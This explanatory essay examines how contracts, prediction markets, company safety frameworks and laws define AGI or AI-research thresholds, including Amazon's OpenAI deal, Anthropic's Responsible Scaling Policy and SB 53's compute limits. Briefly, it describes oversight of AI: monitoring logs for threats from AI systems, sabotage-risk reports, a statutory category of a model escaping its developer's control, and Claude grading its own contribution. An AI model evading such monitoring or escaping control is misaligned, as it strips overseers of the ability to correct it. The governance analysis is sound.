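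The link to AGI comes from press reports. The Information, citing three unnamed people, reported that the $35 billion could depend on OpenAI reaching AGI or going public. Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) cites the Financial Times for the same claim. GeekWire, working from the filings, treated it as speculation. The Information was right about the public listing, which makes the rest of its report more credible. But the companies were still negotiating when the report appeared, and the visible text never mentions AGI. According to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, Amazon announced that the $35 billion would follow within months. That would be very soon for AGI, but Amazon may have been thinking of the listing.

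On the day of the deal, an interviewer asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether the new funding round contained any AGI terms. Altman called AGI "a near term thing" and said OpenAI was "not doing new deals that, like, you know, stop when AGI gets reached" (CNBC transcript, *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, 2026). GeekWire took this as a sign that Amazon's deal had no AGI clause, but his answer is compatible with the press reports, because a payment that falls due at AGI does not stop the deal.

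Amazon paid the rest within about five months. Citing a July 31 filing, PYMNTS reports that Amazon invested $13.7 billion in the second quarter and $21.3 billion after June 30. OpenAI had not gone public, and Amazon did not explain why it paid. In *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, 张 writes that the Financial Times reported neither condition had been met. By that account, Amazon agreed to pay in full only after OpenAI renegotiated its Microsoft contract in April, which allowed OpenAI to use Amazon's cloud. 张 describes the unmet milestone as a major breakthrough in AI technology, which could mean AGI or something less.

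The size of the first payment supports this account, since $13.7 billion covered only part of the remaining shares. If OpenAI had met the milestone, Amazon would have had to buy all of them at once, unless the law allowed it to buy only some. The contract also let Amazon buy any number of shares early.

That option made the milestone less important than the headlines suggested. The price was fixed at about $688 a share, so if AGI made OpenAI more valuable, Amazon would want to buy anyway. The obligation mattered only if OpenAI met the milestone when its shares were worth less than that. At $400 a share, for example, Amazon would have had to pay $35 billion for shares worth about $20 billion, and could have avoided a loss of nearly $15 billion by successfully arguing that OpenAI had not met the milestone. Amazon had already paid by the time Greg Brockman spoke of an "AGI era" in September,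 so whether he was right did not affect this contract.

### Wind speeds and drug approvals

Insurers have long had to write contracts about events that the two sides have opposing interests in proving. An insurer that sells a catastrophe bond pays investors interest, and if a specified disaster happens, it keeps some or all of their money to pay claims. Reuters points out that instrument readings such as wind speed are harder to dispute than an industry's total losses or a government's decision to declare an emergency. But many catastrophe bonds still base payouts on the insurer's actual losses.

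One reason is basis risk, which is the chance that a measurement doesn't match the loss it stands for. Jamaica had a $150 million catastrophe bond whose payout depended on a hurricane's air pressure in set areas around the island. Hurricane Beryl did serious damage there in July 2024, but its pressure was not low enough, so the bond paid nothing. Hurricane Melissa, which was much stronger, triggered the full payment in October 2025, and neither outcome had to be settled in court.

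Suppose a contract requires an investor to pay a developer $10 billion once AI can do most non-physical paid work, and measures this by an expert-graded score of 80 percent on GDPval. GPT-5.5 passed that mark, so both parties would agree on the score and the investor would have had to pay. But the same model failed at more than nine in ten of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects, so AI probably could not yet do most non-physical paid work.

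The reading can also fail to show a capability that a model has. OpenAI published no expert-graded GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra. If the contract had required a score of 90 percent, a later model might have been able to do most non-physical work without ever receiving that score. A weather station keeps recording during a storm, and its operator usually has no stake in the bond, but AI developers often run the tests themselves and decide which results to publish.

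Two companies may still reasonably prefer a measurement to a vague definition, because a wrong measurement moves money from one to the other, while a long lawsuit costs them both money. They can also allow for the risk of a wrong measurement when they agree the price. People outside the contract cannot protect themselves this way, so basis risk is more serious when the measurement determines whether a developer must take safety precautions.

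In takeovers of drug companies, the buyer and seller often disagree about what an experimental drug is worth. They can agree on a lower price now and a further payment later. Reuters says the later payment usually depends on something indisputable, such as whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved the drug by a certain date. This condition has much less basis risk than wind speed, because a company generally can't sell a new drug in the United States without approval. The FDA also makes its own judgment of the evidence and gains nothing from the payment.

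No agency certifies AI systems as AGI, and a developer can sell a system whether or not anyone thinks it qualifies. Parties to a contract with an AGI milestone would have to invent a test and appoint someone to run it, as Microsoft and OpenAI began to do with their expert panel. They could instead use an approval that regulators already give for a narrower purpose, such as permission to sell an AI system that diagnoses a disease. That approval would be easy to verify, but it would be little evidence that the system could do most other work.

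### When one party controls the milestone

Even when an independent regulator decides on approval, the buyer of a drug or device usually decides how much to spend on it and when to apply. If the buyer owes money on approval, it may have a reason to go slowly.

The Delaware courts dealt with this problem in *Fortis Advisors v. Johnson & Johnson*. In 2019 Johnson & Johnson bought Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots, for $3.4 billion and agreed to pay up to $2.35 billion more if Auris's products met certain milestones. Several milestones depended on FDA clearance of a robot called iPlatform. Johnson & Johnson promised to put as much effort into these milestones as it put into its own priority devices. Instead, it made iPlatform compete with a robot it was already developing, then combined the two projects, and iPlatform missed its milestones. In 2024 the Court of Chancery found that Johnson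 & Johnson had broken its promise and ordered it to pay more than $1 billion.

The Delaware Supreme Court upheld most of this decision in January 2026 but reversed it on one milestone. The contract had named a type of FDA clearance meant for devices similar to ones already on sale. The FDA later steered iPlatform to a different route, meant for new kinds of device. The trial judge had extended Johnson & Johnson's promise to the new route, but the Supreme Court limited it to the type named in the contract. The precise wording made the milestone easy to check, but it also made part of the milestone worthless to the sellers once the route changed.

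Buyers sometimes win these cases. In *Himawan v. Cephalon*, also in 2024, the Court of Chancery ruled for Cephalon, a drug company that had bought the developer of an antibody and later stopped seeking approval to use it for a disease of the oesophagus. This contract required the buyer to try as hard as other companies in a similar position would. The judge found that such companies would have stopped too, so Cephalon owed nothing for the missed milestone.

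In both cases the court looked at how much effort the buyer had promised, and did not assume that a party acts wrongly whenever it controls a milestone and misses it. A contract on AGI would therefore need its own promise about effort. If a developer would lose rights once its system qualified as AGI, the contract could require it to submit every new model for the agreed tests within 60 days, with the best available software and a fixed computing budget. A court could check this far more easily than whether a laboratory had tried hard enough to build AGI, since even well-run research may fail.

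The visible parts of Amazon's contract contain no promise by OpenAI to pursue the hidden milestone, but OpenAI had a financial reason to pursue it because meeting it would have brought in money. The greater risk for Amazon was that OpenAI would claim success too early. The companies had agreed to take any dispute to the same Court of Chancery, without a jury. They had also agreed to read any ambiguous term as if both had drafted it, so Amazon could not have asked the judge to resolve a vague definition of AGI against OpenAI merely because OpenAI's lawyers wrote it.

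### Bets on AGI

People who forecast or bet on AGI also need a rule for deciding when it has arrived. Metaculus, a website where users forecast future events, has a long-running question about the date of the first general AI system. To count, a single system must be able to do four things:

- Pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose it as a machine.
- Assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, using suitable robotic hardware.
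- Score at least 75 percent in every subject of the MMLU test and at least 90 percent on average.
- Solve at least 90 percent of the interview-level problems in a programming benchmark called APPS on the first attempt.

The developer can demonstrate these abilities or confidently and credibly state that its system has them. If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts decide by majority vote.

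Polymarket, where people bet money on future events, has offered a much simpler contract on whether OpenAI will announce before 2027 that it has achieved AGI. The contract sets no test of ability. If traders dispute a proposed result, holders of the cryptocurrency UMA vote on it, and those who hold more have more votes. In March 2025, UMA voters wrongly settled a $7 million market as though Ukraine had already agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, and Polymarket gave no refunds.

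The claims Brockman and Jensen Huang made in September 2026 should not have settled either question. Neither said that GPT-6 Astra could do the four things on Metaculus's list, and nobody had shown it building a model car.

The Polymarket contract is harder to judge. Huang does not speak for OpenAI, but Brockman is its president, so someone who had bet on "yes" could argue that his remarks at the launch were an announcement. The better reading is that OpenAI had announced a model and its president had given a personal opinion of it, since he made no formal declaration when reporters asked about one. The contract could have avoided this argument by listing who can make the announcement and where it has to appear.

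The two questions also have opposite kinds of basis risk. The Metaculus question could stay open even if an AI system could do nearly all office work, because no robot could fit the small parts of a model car. A press release about a model that had not changed could settle the Polymarket contract. Its price is therefore a forecast of OpenAI's publicity as much as of its technology, and an employee who knew the company's plans would have an advantage over other bettors.

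## Company promises and safety frameworks

A company that makes a public promise about AGI also decides whether the promise's condition has been met, and it can usually withdraw the promise. In the contracts covered in the last two sections, by contrast, each party had a reason to hold the other to the wording. The best-known public promise about AGI is in OpenAI's Charter.

### The promise to stop and assist

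In the Charter, OpenAI worries that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions. It promises to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, but says the promise might apply, for example, when the project has "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI later cited this clause and the cap on its investors' returns as part of a structure meant to align its incentives with a good outcome.

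The example condition is a forecast, so OpenAI could act on it before AGI exists. That suits a promise meant to prevent a race, but nobody can check such a forecast against a fact. If the chance of success is the same each year, a rival needs a yearly chance of just over 29 percent to meet the condition. Two forecasters who put that chance at 28 and 31 percent would therefore disagree about whether OpenAI should stop. The project's outcome wouldn't settle their disagreement, because a project with a 55 percent chance of success still fails 45 percent of the time.

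In practice, people disagree by far more than this. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, which used a demanding definition of AGI, expected it in 2050. On that forecast, no current project would qualify. Sam Altman called AGI "a near term thing" in February 2026, and on that view several companies might qualify. If Greg Brockman is right that AGI has arrived, the promise has probably lapsed, because OpenAI reached it first.

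The words "before we do" cause another difficulty. Suppose OpenAI has an 80 percent chance of building AGI within two years and a rival has a 60 percent chance. The rival meets the example condition, but OpenAI is ahead and could reasonably say it never promised to assist a project that was behind. It could also deny that the rival is "value-aligned". Feedbagel's *OpenAI's Charter Commitment to Surrender AGI Race to Safety-Focused Competitors* summarises an essay arguing that Anthropic is the kind of project the Charter describes and that OpenAI should give way to it. The essay cites Anthropic's safety culture and training methods, but OpenAI could judge these differently. Only OpenAI could declare the condition met, and doing so would require it to stop competing in its main business.

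### OpenAI's principles of April 2026

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five principles for OpenAI on April 26, the day before the company amended its contract with Microsoft. None includes a promise to stop or to assist a rival. In the closest passage, Altman expects periods in which OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it goes further. This could cover more situations than the Charter's promise, since no rival has to be close to AGI. But it is a prediction, with no condition that would oblige OpenAI to act.

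Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer competitor. That goes further than Altman's text, which doesn't withdraw the Charter. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website on June 24, with the promise to step aside unchanged. Altman also committed to being transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", and he announced no change to this one. The promise therefore seems to remain formally in force, but a rival would be unwise to count on it, because Altman's text was an obvious place for OpenAI to repeat it if the company meant to keep it.

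Altman may have left it out on principle. Euronews notes that earlier that month he compared AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and said the only remedy was for nobody to have the ring. On that view, helping even a careful rival reach AGI first would be a mistake.

### AGI in OpenAI's legal mission

AGI also appears in the mission that binds OpenAI's nonprofit. *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording through the nonprofit's filings. In 2024 OpenAI shortened the statement from several sentences to one, which gives the mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". The new version dropped the word "safely", a change that *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) connects with the company's conversion to a for-profit business.

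The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, could have opposed that conversion. In October 2025 they allowed it in return for written undertakings. The new company took on the nonprofit's mission. On safety and security questions, its directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests, and a safety committee of the nonprofit can order the company to hold back a model.

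These commitments work without a definition of AGI. The committee can hold back any model it considers unsafe, whether or not anyone calls it AGI. An attorney general who accused OpenAI of abandoning its mission would have more trouble applying the phrase "benefits all of humanity" than "artificial general intelligence", since almost any product benefits some people and harms others.

In his first lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in California in February 2024, Elon Musk asked the court to rule that GPT-4 was AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. He withdrew that suit in June and started another in federal court in August. By the time Musk v. Altman reached a jury in 2026, the dispute was mainly about whether OpenAI's leaders had turned a charity that Musk helped to fund into a business for private gain. The 2019 Microsoft contract, which included a definition of AGI, was only an exhibit,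 and the jury could decide what Musk had been promised and what was done with his money without deciding what AGI means.

### Thresholds for AI that does AI research

The companies' safety frameworks mostly avoid the term AGI and name particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons. The closest they come to AGI is a threshold for AI that can do AI research. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the reason is that such AI could speed up progress so much that all the other dangers arrive very quickly. This version took effect on July 8, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2.

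Anthropic's threshold is met if either of two conditions holds. The first is that its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at up to five times their cost. If Anthropic's researchers cost $1 billion a year, AI that did all their work for $4 billion would meet this condition. It would fail a test that required AI to cost no more than the people it replaced, but a laboratory in a hurry might well pay that much, so the looser limit makes sense for a safety rule.

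The second is "dramatic acceleration", meaning that Anthropic observes or expects twice the normal rate of progress in AI capabilities, or two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate gives a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, because each year's gain multiplies the last. The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for much of the change.

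OpenAI and Google DeepMind have set similar thresholds at different levels. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, has two levels for AI that improves itself. A model is "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. The table compares the next level, "Critical", with Anthropic's threshold and those in the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. For each company, a model can reach a threshold by either replacing researchers or speeding up progress.

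| Framework | Whom AI must replace or surpass | Cost condition | Speed of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | All of its research scientists and engineers | Within a factor of five | Twice the fastest sustained rate without AI |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Any team at Google that works on improving AI | About equal, with all costs included | Much faster than in 2020–2024, for example twice as fast |
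| OpenAI "Critical", April 2025 | The best research scientists | None | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

If AI doubled a company's progress, the company would reach Anthropic's threshold and probably Google DeepMind's, but fall well short of OpenAI's fivefold standard. Google DeepMind's cost condition is the hardest for AI to meet. "All costs" should include checking the AI's work, so a system could do everything a Google team does and still fall below the threshold because people had to read its results.

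The consequences differ even more. Under the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI had to protect a "High" model against theft and stop developing a "Critical" one until it had worked out adequate safeguards. OpenAI later rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity and released it, so the rating does not ban release. Google DeepMind recommended stronger protection against theft, with the highest level for AI that could replace a research team.

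At its own threshold, Anthropic plans to carry out ambitious security research and test Claude's behaviour systematically. It also plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for threats from people or AI systems. It aims to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than the outside hackers it pays to look for them. It will report on all of this, subject to review by at least one outside expert. None of these steps requires it to stop. Separately, Anthropic recommends that every developer at this level make a strong case that nobody, including the developer's chief executive, could use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says of its recommendations for all developers that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

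### How Anthropic met its threshold

Anthropic's view of whether it had reached the threshold changed within days in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the filing for Anthropic's share listing. On November 2 the company warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9 it published a safety assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. On November 10 it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

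The last two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic's research is heading. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. A company preparing to sell shares has a legal reason to disclose risks early and broadly, so the filing may have required stricter disclosure than the policy did. Anthropic also admits in the filing that in the past it noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened.

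Outsiders had already questioned the company's earlier answer. In a public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a fuller private version gave a central estimate slightly under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. The nonprofit evaluator METR, which saw the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking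 it had not.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's broader assessment put the pace of progress at Anthropic at about twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's definition, which sets the threshold at a doubling, is far more exact than OpenAI's "most economically valuable work", but an estimate with such a wide range can't show exactly when that threshold is crossed. This matters less than it seems under the rule for early and late triggers given at the start. If the chance that the pace has doubled is about one half, precautions are worth taking whenever acting too late would do more harm than acting too early, which is almost certainly the case for logging and security research.

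The choice of baseline can also decide whether the rate of progress has doubled. Suppose a company's models gained 10 points a year on some scale until 2024, 15 points in 2025 because it bought more chips, and 24 points in 2026. The 2026 gain is 2.4 times the rate before 2025 but only 1.6 times the 2025 rate. Anthropic was fairly confident in August that the speed-up of 2025 had causes other than AI. If that speed-up lasted long enough to count as sustained progress, it raises the baseline against which a doubling of Anthropic's progress is measured.

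### How much help from AI doubles the pace

Part of the disagreement is about how much an increase in researchers' output speeds up progress. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of progress takes far more than doubling researchers' output. Cotra works at METR but did not work on its assessment.

Anthropic's own example illustrates Cotra's argument. The doubled rate is an 81-fold gain in a year. If computing power still grows threefold, better algorithms have to supply the other 27-fold, and since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, algorithms must improve three times as fast as before. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so the pace of discovery grows with the square root of labour. To go three times as fast with the same chips, researchers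 would have to do 3² = 9 times as much work. Cotra estimates 4 to 9 times at first, rising to perhaps 10 as the easy discoveries run out. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times from the company's internal models. She concludes that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

Anthropic had earlier estimated that doubling progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it was seeing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. If the gain was about fourfold, Anthropic's estimate implied that doubling progress would take a gain of about 40 times, whereas Redwood's author thinks about 5 times would be enough. The staff's figure of 12 times would be well above Redwood's threshold but far below the one implied by Anthropic's earlier estimate.

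The reported gains are weak evidence because people judge their own productivity badly. Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his personal opinion, calculates that this implies more than a doubling of each researcher's effective output if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. AI tends to write long code, so each line may well be worth less. Anthropic's policy avoids this problem by measuring progress directly, but it can do so only after the faster research has produced better models.

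### Claude's 26 percent

Anthropic also publishes a measure of the share of its research that AI does. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed this as one of three figures that would let the public see what happens inside AI laboratories. The company estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February.

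IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July and sorted them into a tree of categories, with 378 at the finest level. Claude then studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader rated it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Led", the level just below full autonomy, means that AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously, but it was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of it.

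The 26 percent figure is a labour measure, like those in OpenAI's Charter and Nilsson's employment test, and like them it depends on what is counted. If all 378 categories counted equally, Claude would lead about 98 of them. If those categories took up half as much staff time as the average one, Claude would lead only 13 percent of the hours. Leading a task is also a lower standard than replacing the person, who still has to supervise.

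Claude graded its own share of the work, which is an obvious weakness. Overly generous grading in both months would inflate the 26 percent more than the rise since February, so the rise is better evidence. But part of the rise may come from the cut-off between levels. A small increase in Claude's share of a task, from just below "led" to just above, would make the task count in full instead of not at all.

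Even if the figure is accurate, it can't show that progress has doubled. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly and people did everything else at the old speed, one task after another, the work as a whole would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). Any speedup beyond that would have to come mostly from the work Claude and people do together.

The threshold is also a poor guide to paid work in general, because Anthropic's staff know Claude unusually well, can use models that nobody else has, and do much of their work in code. An insurer or a hospital could get far less from the same models. But one laboratory is the right place to look for the danger the threshold is meant to detect, because AI that speeds up AI research could cause trouble long before it can do most jobs.

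### Who decides and who can check

Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated member of staff, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect Anthropic's public purpose, receive the decision afterwards. Both must approve it in advance only if the company relies heavily on the argument that other developers' AI makes the danger unavoidable.

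Anthropic's policy requires it to give an outside reviewer a nearly complete version of any report that covers a model past the AI-research threshold and leaves out important evidence. The reviewer can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, needs the Trust's approval, and may publish criticism. At least 200 employees also see the full report. They can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and the company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to silence safety concerns.

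The reviewer cannot always publish the reasons for its conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a serious reason, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could spread the danger the threshold is about. The cuts also protect Anthropic's trade secrets, and readers cannot tell which purpose a particular cut served. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that nearly all evidence about the automation of AI research comes from "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. An outside evaluator with access to internal data is a clear improvement, but that access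 depends on the company's consent.

The company can also rewrite the threshold. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust, which has no veto. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect. It issued five versions between February 24 and July 8, 2026. The table shows what happened to the AI-research threshold, based on Anthropic's published change history and the July text.

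| Version | What the threshold covered |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | AI that could fully automate entry-level AI research, with a second level for dramatic acceleration |
| February 2026 | AI that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | The same, with a clarification that "progress" meant AI capabilities and not researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | AI that could replace all the company's researchers, or double the fastest sustained rate of progress |

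Replacing every researcher is much harder than automating entry-level work. On February 10, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the entry-level threshold, but said that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it liked. Two weeks later it issued the rewritten policy. The timing looks bad, but the old threshold was flawed, since nobody had agreed what an entry-level researcher does. The main consequence of crossing it would also have been a report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, which the company had already promised for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

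### The dropped commitment to pause

In a larger change, the February rewrite replaced Anthropic's commitment to pause with published goals, regular risk reports and recommendations for the whole industry. Under the original 2023 policy, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, regardless of what other companies did.

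Anthropic's reason is that the danger to society depends on every developer. If one company paused while the others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. OpenAI had made a similar reservation in April 2025, saying it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit.

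Critics answer that the original commitment was valuable because it was unconditional. If Anthropic had meant to pause only when its rivals did, it could have said so in 2023, and employees, customers and lawmakers would have known what they were relying on. The company did always say it would revise the policy, as defenders point out, but a right to revise the details of a promise is different from a right to drop it when it becomes hard to keep.

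Anthropic's argument about rivals is plausible, and a promise it would have broken under pressure might have been worse than no promise. But every leading company can make the same argument. Each then continues because the others would, even if all would prefer to stop.

Anthropic retains one commitment to delay. If it has built, or will imminently build, a model past the AI-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. In its Charter, OpenAI promised nearly the reverse, that it would stop if a careful rival was close to AGI. After Anthropic's determination of November 10, the first half of Anthropic's condition may be close to being met. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month, so Anthropic could hardly claim clear evidence that no competitor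 would soon have such a model.

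## What laws use as triggers

*California SB 53* (2025) makes some company promises legally binding. A large AI developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it, or risk a fine for each violation. The company still writes its own thresholds and can change them, but it must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. These duties apply only to developers that used enough computing power to train a model and had enough revenue. Neither these duties nor those in the EU's AI Act or New York's RAISE Act depend on AGI.

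### Thresholds in the main AI laws

The EU's AI Act covers "general-purpose AI models", which it defines as models with "significant generality" that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. As a rough guide, the European Commission includes any model that took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, images or video. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meant for models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on other evidence, such as benchmark results or the number of business users.

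SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher. A "frontier model" is one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

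New York's amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate) uses the same two numbers and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois also has a law of this kind, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The table includes California's SB 1047, a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | A wide range of tasks, with 10²³ operations as a guide | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data |
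| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Testing for serious risks and reducing them, reporting serious incidents, security |
| SB 53 and RAISE, frontier developer | More than 10²⁶ operations | A basic report on each new frontier model, reporting serious incidents |
| SB 53 and RAISE, large frontier developer | More than 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | A published safety framework and assessments of catastrophic risk |
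| SB 1047 (vetoed) | More than 10²⁶ operations, costing more than $100 million | A safety plan, outside audits and the ability to shut the model down |

SB 53 is meant to prevent "catastrophic risk," which it defines as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Computing power and revenue determine which companies must look for these risks, and each company's own framework determines which capabilities require safeguards.

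### Why lawmakers count operations

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review these definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. Under the law, the department should look for simple definitions that let developers tell before training whether they will be covered and let outsiders verify the result.

A definition of AGI would do badly on all three. To find out whether a model outperforms people at most paid work, a developer would have to train it first and then run tests that experts would dispute. Computing power is much easier to predict. For most language models, the main training run takes about

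6 × *N* × *D*

operations, where *N* is the number of parameters in use (the values a model learns) and *D* is the number of tokens it reads. A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just below the American threshold. With 34 trillion tokens, it would be just above. The developer knows both numbers before it starts.

Lawmakers also wanted to spare small companies. SB 53's stated aim is to track the most advanced systems while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, objected that the original RAISE Act would have imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". A duty that depended on AGI would have been far less specific than the ones she objected to.

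Computing power is a flawed trigger because it measures what goes into a model rather than what the model can do. Newsom gave this as a reason for vetoing SB 1047, arguing that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold but lighter duties. SB 53 states that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need another law.

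### Claude models below the threshold

The situation SB 53 anticipated arose quickly. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan was mainly discussing how AI companies could slow down together, but his figure also matters for the state laws. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

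SB 53 would not apply to Anthropic if the company had never started training a model above 10²⁶ operations, even though it took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic has probably started training one. A commenter replying to backslashN's post pointed out that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to exceed the threshold. If one does, Anthropic is a large frontier developer. But the duties to assess and report risks cover only its frontier models, so it could release a very capable Claude model below the threshold without the report that SB 53 requires for a larger one. Anthropic publishes safety assessments anyway, but a competitor in the same position might not.

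The gap will probably widen. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, training algorithms become three times as efficient. A level of ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would then take

10²⁶ / 3ᵗ

operations after *t* years, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years. Kaplan even thinks that a developer working as fast as it can might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in one training run, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). He still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Companies use more and more of it for experiments and for generating training data, and a count of one model's training can miss both.

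The EU's AI Act works better for now, because a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is well above its threshold. The Act's preamble also counts computing power used to generate synthetic training data, which SB 53 does not mention. This matters when a developer uses a large model's output to train a small one with similar abilities, a method called distillation. New York's original law covered such models if the computing cost more than $5 million, according to the legal publisher JD Supra, but the amended definition leaves them out.

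机器之心 reports that Anthropic has been calling for a threshold of 10²⁵ operations since June 2026. At a threefold gain each year, this threshold would offset about 25 months of progress. In October, the technology investor David Sacks objected to a draft federal bill from Anthropic that used this number. He warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

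Start-ups might worry about a threshold of 10²⁵ operations because many could raise enough money to train a model that reaches it. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, training with 10²⁵ operations costs roughly $14 million, compared with $139 million for 10²⁶. Sacks is right that the lower threshold would reach much smaller companies as chips get cheaper. But a revenue test can spare them the heaviest duties, and a start-up's small size is a poor reason to assume its model is safe if the model is as capable as last year's best Claude.

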